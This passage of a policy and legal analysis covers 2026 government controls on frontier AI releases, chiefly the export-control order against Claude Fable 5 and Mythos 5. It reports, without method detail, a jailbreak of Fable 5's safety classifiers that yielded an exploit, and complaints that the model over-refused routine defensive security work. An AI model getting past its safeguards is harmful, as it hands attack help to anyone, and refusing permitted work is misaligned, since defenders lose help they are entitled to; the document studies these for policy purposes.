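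The 13-day preview was too short to give defenders much of a head start. At Anthropic's average of 14 days per patch, a partner who found a flaw on the first day would finish repairing it one day after the public launch on 9 July. The public version had safeguards, so attackers did not gain the model's full abilities that day. But the preview was more useful to the people testing the model than to the partners repairing software with it.

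### Gold Eagle

Officials can also work with the companies that use these models through the clearinghouse for software flaws. Its legal basis is Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The order directs the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and others (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026).

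A clearinghouse is useful because strong models produce so many findings. Suppose that three banks use such a model to search the same open-source library. Without coordination they pay for the same search three times, and the library's maintainer gets three reports of one flaw. Steptoe, a law firm, lists the clearinghouse's tasks under the order:

1. coordinate the scanning, so that searches do not collide;
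2. find flaws and confirm that they are real;
3. decide which repairs come first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It belongs to the Treasury, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws under the government's existing authorities. The announcement does not cover who may use a model.

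Three days later the broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration was also taking over the choice of organisations that get frontier models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Only one source seems to have linked this to Gold Eagle. On that account, Anthropic would need Washington's agreement before adding a partner to Glasswing, and so would OpenAI for Daybreak, its programme for organisations that use its models in cyber security. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

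Gold Eagle's legal basis, members and tasks are on the public record, but the claim that it has power over partner lists comes from an unnamed source. Retellings of CNBC's story also need care. The Next Web's headline presents the claim as fact. Quartz (2026) adds that Fable 5 was still under restrictions in late July, although Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had reported its return at the start of the month.

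The order gives the claim little support. Section 2(d) deals with flaws and section 3 with trusted partners, and neither lets officials refuse a customer. Officials could still influence the lists informally. The National Cyber Director helps run the clearinghouse, and his office had just made the GPT-5.6 request. Officials who coordinate the search for flaws would have opinions about who should get the best tools for it, and a developer that wanted quick attention for its partners' findings might well listen to those officials.

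### How later releases went

OpenAI's next major model was GPT-6 Astra, the first it rated "Critical" for cyber security. In August the company promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing it. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

OpenAI then released Astra in two stages. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised it to most paying ChatGPT customers and to software developers "over the coming days". Users on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan were to get no access, according to Geo News' *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The version for ordinary customers could review code for security and write patches, but it refused more advanced tasks, such as writing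 a proof of concept (a small working exploit that demonstrates a flaw).

A small group of "alpha testers" had the full cyber abilities first. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026). OpenAI again declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend less restricted access to other defenders through Daybreak in the following weeks.

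So most paying customers were to wait only days for the more dangerous model, though they had waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could justify this because it had already spent weeks on safeguards and was holding back the riskiest abilities separately. A partner list matters most for those abilities, so customers with ordinary tasks, such as spreadsheets, have no reason to wait while someone vets partners such as power companies.

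OpenAI's account of Astra contains nothing about officials approving customers. The company planned to widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI seems to have chosen its own partners, including the government. But the White House's framework for reviewing models had been ready since August and was still secret, so officials may have influenced the choice without either side disclosing it.

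The table also covers several models from later in the autumn. "Not established" means that the question remains open, and it isn't evidence that there was no review or partner stage.

| Model | Government review before general release | Partner stage | Stated wait for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI tested it | Yes, roughly 20 customers at first | "Coming weeks"; in fact 13 days |
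| GPT-6 Astra | US government among the alpha testers; use of the 30-day review not established | Yes, through Daybreak, with a smaller group for advanced cyber work | "Coming days" for most paying customers; "coming weeks" for more advanced cyber work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Britain's AISI tested a pre-launch version; US review not established | Not established | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
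| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Britain's AISI tested a pre-release version; US review not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 | Not established, though Google DeepMind has a testing agreement with CAISI | Not established | Not established |

### Four difficult candidates

A large software company that repairs its own products is an easy choice for a trusted partner. A rule for choosing partners also has to deal with harder candidates.

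An attack on a rural hospital without security staff could kill people, but early access to a model would probably do the hospital little good. Nobody there could tell a real flaw from a false report, and attackers could reach the model through a badly protected account. The hospital would qualify under a rule that admits every essential service, but not under one that requires strong security. It gains more if its software supplier is the partner, provided that someone then installs the patches.

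OpenAI promised Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits to strengthen government agencies, utilities and other essential services, according to *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026). The credits also pay for training and support, and a nonprofit that helps public bodies block cyberattacks will provide some of the training. A public hospital may find this help easier to use than a private hospital would.

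A foreign bank that processes a large share of American payments would be near the front of the queue if partners were chosen by what they do, but it might wait for months if they were chosen by who owns them. Axios reported in early July that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models, even as it and Anthropic went ahead with the plan to bring in partners from more than 15 countries. Officials have some reason for caution, because they can't easily supervise staff and servers abroad and another government might press the bank to share what it finds. But an attack on the bank would disrupt American payments whoever owned it. A developer could give access only to the team that runs the bank's US systems, although export rules may complicate even that if some of the team are foreign nationals.

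The difficulty with open-source maintainers is vetting them. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use, yet have no employer or security department and not want to reveal a home address. Years of public contributions are better evidence of good faith than most companies could offer, though a patient attacker could build up the same record.

Such a maintainer can do much with an ordinary subscription, since the public version of Astra reviews code and writes patches. Sorting good reports from bad ones is harder with that version. A proof of concept is often the quickest way to find out whether a reported flaw is real, and writing one was among the tasks Astra refused at launch. Maintainers who already receive more reports than they can check would benefit greatly from this ability. A developer could grant it only for the maintainer's own project, which would limit the damage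 if someone stole the account.

The last candidate is a competitor of the developer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, because too many people depend on Microsoft's software to leave the company out. A small rival whose cloud service hosts a few hundred clinics would be easier to refuse, and nobody could tell whether the reason was security or business. The developer can also legitimately worry that a rival could use the model's answers to train a competing model. Contract terms can forbid this, and account monitoring can detect large-scale copying.

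Letting officials choose who gets early access would remove the developer's conflict of interest but could replace it with a political one. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could discriminate between companies, which would have no legal recourse. They were mainly discussing developers seeking to sell their models, but a company refused early access to a model would be in much the same position.

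### Published criteria or discretion

Mingyan Liu's October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have NIST consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and then publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners. Liu argues that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible without established criteria. The list of partners is also secret, and in August Nolan wrote that much of the industry did not know who was on it.

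Criteria based on function would help with most of the difficult candidates. The bank would qualify because of the payments it handles, the maintainer would qualify because of the code, and the competitor would face the same questions as everyone else. But these criteria would only identify who needs a model, and someone also has to check whether the applicant can protect it. A strict security test would again favour large companies, so the criteria would have to allow limited access for people like the maintainer and access through a supplier for places like the hospital.

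Officials have serious reasons to want discretion in choosing partners. They may know from secret sources that an otherwise suitable company has an intruder in its network. The best partners also depend on the model. If tests show that it is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, the makers of those systems should get it first, regardless of the previous year's list. Published rules would help an attacker design a front company that meets them. A formal application process might easily have taken longer than the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview.

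Most of these reasons support discretion in choosing among eligible organisations, but they are much weaker reasons to keep the eligibility criteria secret. An attacker learns little from a rule that partners must run or maintain widely used systems, keep records of who uses the model and report any breach. Officials could publish these criteria without naming the partners. They could also still refuse a qualified applicant on secret grounds, as long as someone outside their office can review the decision.

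The change will probably become necessary anyway as the number of users grows. Officials could review about 20 names one by one in June, but no White House office can do that for the hundreds of thousands of users Anthropic eventually expects. With written criteria, developers could handle the routine applications and leave the doubtful ones to officials.

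## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used a mandatory export-control order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls are federal rules on sending goods, software and technology abroad, and in AI they had until then applied almost entirely to chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

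### Launch, recall and return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but the public Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for its Glasswing partners. When Fable 5 users made certain requests about cyber security or biology, Anthropic redirected them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

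The government then learned of the bypass that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported. Officials tried but failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'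 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its other models available.

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out of them as much as possible, which reduced friction. Meanwhile, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal and technical basis of what they called "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

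Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, two weeks after his first letter. He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

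On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter telling Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on bringing Mythos 5 back to the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad, although it no longer legally needed permission.

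### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the most detailed public account of the administration's case. Rozenshtein summarises this account, which differs from Anthropic's on almost every important point.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The "operability of a cyber weapon", in Sacks's words | A few software flaws, and code showing how to exploit one of them |
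| Could other models do the same? | Officials gave no public answer | Yes, including older and weaker ones |
| How did Anthropic respond to the warning? | It refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model | It called the order a misunderstanding, and its statements mention no such request |
| What evidence did Anthropic receive? | Lutnick gave no details in the letter | Only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June |

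Anthropic tested its claim about other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other available models. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities in question were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

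Anthropic's account became slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June, Anthropic described only minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that the model had, in one case, produced the exploit demonstration.

The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave the administration a better argument than the flaws themselves did. Fable 5 contained the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and someone had just got past them. Even if a bypass yields something harmless at first, it might yield something worse later.

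Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A bypass can therefore unlock requests within the margin without unlocking the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had reached a borderline task that defenders carry out every day.

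The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether someone could extend the bypass from borderline tasks to dangerous ones. Government and private testers had looked for a broad failure before launch and found none, and Anthropic knew of none by 30 June. Officials have published nothing that contradicts this. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, but there is much less evidence about whether the company took the warning seriously enough in the days before the letter.

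Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers praised the safeguards, unless the researchers formed their view only after the order or officials worried about the model's abilities even with strong safeguards.

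An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. By that reasoning, even fully repairing the safeguards would not have been enough. Yet when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that an item reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the government wants to block.

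### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives 99.9%, a more precise figure than Anthropic published. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The figure applies to one technique and does not measure performance against others. If exactly 99% of attempts were blocked, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects anything that gets through to lack the detail an attacker needs.

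The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work, though Anthropic did not say how much more. When misuse is rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly stopped one harmless request in 1,000, it would stop about 100 harmless requests for each real attempt. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much routine defensive work.

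Anthropic promised the government early access for testers and quick reports of serious bypasses. It also promised to show officials its threat reports before publication and to take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws. It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and give officials a large amount of computing power for tests. It would also work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

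Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5 and began forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Nobody has explained which of these steps persuaded Lutnick. On 26 June he cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without elaborating. The order of events is consistent with the classifier having mattered most for Fable 5, since Mythos 5 returned earlier to organisations the government had approved by name. As far as is known, officials did not require Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. They had barred foreigners from using the models, then let all of them back after a change to the safeguards that applied equally to Americans.

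### The legal basis of the order

For the order to be lawful, the Commerce Department has to be right about four things:

1. An AI model is something that export law covers.
2. Officials may impose a licence requirement on it by writing to one company.
3. Letting a foreign person use the model counts as an export.
4. The danger justifies a rule for every country.

Congress gave the department its powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them to issue the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

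A model's weights arguably fit that description. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for certain weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Lutnick's letter went further by naming the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a first and notes that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use would require the models.

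The department can more easily defend the form of the order. BIS uses an is-informed letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. BIS had sent such letters to the chip company NVIDIA about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). BIS can also issue them without formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place in Anthropic's case.

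Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence by notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The worldwide scope is hard to derive from section 744.22, which is about particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on that basis. The department could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in any country, which is a fair reason to be careful with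 unknown customers abroad. But that risk does little to justify locking out a British engineer whom Anthropic employs and supervises.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

Under U.S. export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle opens a file of controlled source code, for example, the law treats the employer as having exported the code to France. The rule doesn't cover lawful permanent residents, because the regulations don't treat them as foreign persons.

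Suppose the engineer types a question into Fable 5. The question goes to a server, where the model runs and sends back text. The engineer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Whether Anthropic has released any technology depends on what the government is controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government might control | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
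|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get such an output | The letter covers whole models and names no type of output |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The third possibility matches the letter most closely but has the weakest support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS wrote that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS added in a 2016 rule that neither seeing an item briefly nor having potential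 access to it is necessarily a release.

Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

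The department's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign company could copy much of a model's ability this way without access to the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this, so it is awkward for the company to argue that users take away nothing of value.

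Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can hardly read. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable 5 should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

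The comparison is strong but imperfect. BIS explicitly excluded object code, but it has written no such exclusion for the answers of AI models. Distilling a model also doesn't require reconstructing the original, only training another that works about as well. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it could justify limiting bulk use by unknown customers, but not stopping a student in Toronto from asking a single question.

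Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations already cover, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the dispute about access because Anthropic plainly releases each answer to the user. It would also fit what officials said they feared.

However, the theory covers only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department has to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein points out that the two sides disagreed about this. Harvard Law Review adds that the answers did not exist yet, so the department is again relying on the potential access that BIS had said was not a release.

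Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the order as a whole. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's side. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, he writes, and a quick, broad suspension is the cautious choice when officials suspect a serious leak, because they can examine the technical merits afterwards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would lose in court, because judges give it considerable leeway on national security. In March, commentators predicted that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would quickly fail in court, but that case was still going on in June.

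That leeway would probably help the department most on how dangerous the models were, which officials know more about than judges. It should help less on the meaning of "release", which depends on the text of a regulation. The order was therefore most defensible as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, and least defensible as applied to ordinary users, who received only the models' answers.

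### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The start-up's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It also wanted its access restored during the case to keep its business from being destroyed, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). The company argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 act.

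Legion also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, bars the president from restricting those. This argument looks weaker than the one about Lutnick's powers, because Lutnick relied on a different law, which has no such limit.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal had become public by early December 2026. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that officials might issue such an order again, and a remark Kessler made in July gives that argument some support. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If the court dismisses the case as moot, BIS's power over remote use of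 models will remain untested.

### Later use of the power

No later order of this kind against an AI model is publicly known. Is-informed letters are confidential, so a minor one could have gone unnoticed, but one that shut down a widely used model would almost certainly have been noticed.

In November BIS also restricted remote use of advanced American chips. Companies in China can use these chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending such chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment for 60 days.

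BIS attached this licence to the chip, which physically crosses a border, so it did not need to claim that the person renting the computing power receives an export. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed the control category for model weights. To restrict another model today, Lutnick would again have to issue a letter and defend the same disputed reading of "export".

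### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment method and approximate location, none of which reveals citizenship. From this information, Anthropic could not distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from an American one. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know they exist.

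Shutting Fable 5 down was the only safe way to comply that evening, because a hasty check for foreign users would have missed too many of them. The model was available to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million were foreign and the check correctly identified 99.9% of them, Anthropic would still have served 100,000 people without a licence. Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties in his letter.

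Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* traces the difficulty to the purpose of the rules. Lawmakers wrote them for separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, but Lutnick applied them to a service that anyone can use at any time. Anthropic would have had to check the person behind every question, whereas a company that ships machine tools can check each buyer before shipping.

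The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as well as a foreign one, but the order still let Anthropic serve Americans while barring its own foreign researchers from working on the model, including some it might have needed to fix the bypass. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find flaws in important systems. This removed one of the tools for strengthening American networks, which may have been what officials wanted time to do.

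Lutnick could have written a narrower order in several ways.

| Narrower order | What it would have preserved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict only Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for partners | The public would still have lost Fable 5 |
| Exempt approved partners and Anthropic's staff from the start | Mythos 5 for defenders, and the staff needed for repairs | Officials would have needed a list of partners on the first day |
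| Restrict only the countries and military users in section 744.22 | Both models for most users | A front company elsewhere could hide the real user |
| Restrict only dangerous outputs | Fable 5 for all other work | It would have relied on the classifiers in dispute |
| Publish technical limits for all developers | A predictable rule that treats similar models alike | It would have taken too long for an emergency |

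Exempting partners and staff would have been the easiest improvement. Lutnick granted this exemption two weeks later under the same legal powers. The public would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June, but defenders would have kept Mythos 5, and Anthropic's whole team could have worked on the safeguards.

Restricting particular countries would have let far more people keep their access, and a developer can check a location or a company's owners more easily than each user's citizenship. But a country-based restriction would not have satisfied an official who believed the bypass was a cyber weapon, because anyone with a foreign accomplice could have evaded it. How narrow the order should have been therefore depends partly on who was right about the risk. Lutnick could have helped settle that by giving Anthropic the evidence in writing and a day or two to respond. If the company had refused to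 act on a clear warning, the case for an immediate order would be much stronger, and officials could have shown this by publishing their request.

The government could have published a rule once the emergency was over. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the export list that BIS could use for models above stated technical limits. Developers would then know in advance which abilities worried the government.

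Such a rule would also have addressed the complaint that officials singled out one company. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to other developers' models with similar abilities. The administration reportedly had no plans to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order, which made it harder to present as a purely technical judgement. Officials did have a technical reason to treat Fable 5 differently, because the model behind its safeguards was stronger than its competitors. But GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws described in the Amazon report, and both stayed available throughout the 18 days.

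## When a voluntary request works as a requirement

The export-control order was binding on Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6. But a company may feel unable to refuse a request because of what officials could do next. Four questions help to show how voluntary a request is:

1. What happens if the company refuses?
2. Does the company know the criteria it has to meet?
3. Does the request end by a set date?
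4. Can anyone independent review it?

Whether a voluntary request works as a requirement depends most on the consequences of refusal. If a company can refuse without consequences, it can freely agree even to a vague request with no end date. If refusing could harm the company, clear criteria and a deadline help it judge how serious the harm would be, and a reviewer gives it a way to object.

| Arrangement | Refusal | Criteria | End date | Independent review |
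|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | No announced penalty | Public outline, but no standard for passing | None announced | None announced |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | No penalty in the order, but officials keep their other powers | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | 30 days at most for government access; no limit on the partner stage | None; developers get no enforceable rights |
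| GPT-5.6 request | Untested, because OpenAI agreed | None published | None set; the limits lasted 13 days | None |
| June export-control order | Civil and criminal penalties | None given in the letter | None set; the controls lasted 18 days | Courts, though none is known to have ruled |

The testing agreements are the closest to voluntary. The export-control order was the only one of the four with explicit penalties, but it was also the easiest to challenge, as Legion LegalTech did in court. A company that receives an informal request has no formal decision to appeal.

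### A refusal and what followed

American officials seem to have met one refusal in June. The official who told Axios about the request to pause Anthropic's release also said that the request's failure prompted the export-control letter. If that is true, officials used a compulsory power because a voluntary request had not worked. Other developers could reasonably conclude that the same might happen to them.

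This account seems to contradict a later Axios report, which called the GPT-5.6 request the first time the government had "preemptively" asked an American company to restrict a launch. But Fable 5 was probably already on sale when officials made their request to Anthropic. Anthropic launched the model on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon told officials about the safeguard bypass on Thursday night, according to an Axios timeline quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2*. David Sacks said the bypass led officials to ask Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it.

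Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times, so officials could have objected earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* also describes a White House request over Mythos, apparently from before the June order. If that request concerned wider access to Mythos Preview, which partners had been using since April, it also came after the model's first release. Axios's description is therefore accurate if it means the first publicly known request made before a model's launch. GPT-5.6 was not the first model that officials had asked a company to restrict.

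### Means of pressure

Export controls were the most immediate means of pressure. The Commerce Department had caused a worldwide shutdown with one letter, and OpenAI also had customers abroad. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that an order used in this way becomes a standing tool that any administration can turn against any AI company.

The government could also stop buying a company's products. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

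In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws after the company refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

The financial threat to Anthropic went well beyond its government contracts. Its agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the designation and related restrictions stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. These figures appear in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District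 of California. Lin suspended one designation and the wider bans on 26 March. The other designation was a matter for the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic was still fighting it when the export-control order arrived.

### Evidence that pressure changed a decision

The clearest evidence of a threat comes from the dispute with the military. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic's description of the meeting is undisputed. The company refused, so even an explicit threat did not get officials what they wanted.

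The June order changed what Anthropic did, and the company made its commitments to the government before Fable 5 returned. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government on future releases. Lutnick thus obtained voluntary promises while a compulsory order was in force. Anthropic might have made some of them anyway, since it already let officials test its models and had called for stronger safeguards.

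There is less direct evidence about OpenAI. The company said it accepted the limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It evidently thought refusing would make a wide release slower or less certain, but it did not say why.

Sources quoted by Tom's Hardware said that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval from government agencies. Axios's milder account of their conversation did not include a warning. If Lutnick did give one, the request worked much like a requirement, whatever its legal form. But Tom's Hardware also says that he gave the warning even though OpenAI had agreed to the delay, so it may have reinforced a decision the company had already made.

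Everything else about OpenAI's motives is inference from timing. Its main competitor, Anthropic, had just shut down two models because of an export-control order, and Altman very likely considered that. Both companies were also exploring stock market listings, which a long dispute with the government could have disrupted. But OpenAI had begun discussing the GPT-5.6 release with officials before Anthropic shut down its models. No public statement or document connects OpenAI's decision to export controls, procurement or Anthropic's designation.

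### Collaboration or an unwritten licence

The White House describes its involvement as cooperation. LaCasse reports that spokeswoman Liz Huston called Executive Order 14409 a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". In July another official told Axios that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary, and pointed to the order's clause against mandatory licensing. A source familiar with the GPT-5.6 request said officials wanted to be sure the model's safeguards were adequate. On this account, the administration was not "suddenly taking a heavier hand".

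A company that agrees to a government request has not necessarily given in to pressure. A company with a model that can break into computer networks has its own reasons to talk to the government. For example, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before giving it to anyone outside the company, while it was suing the government.

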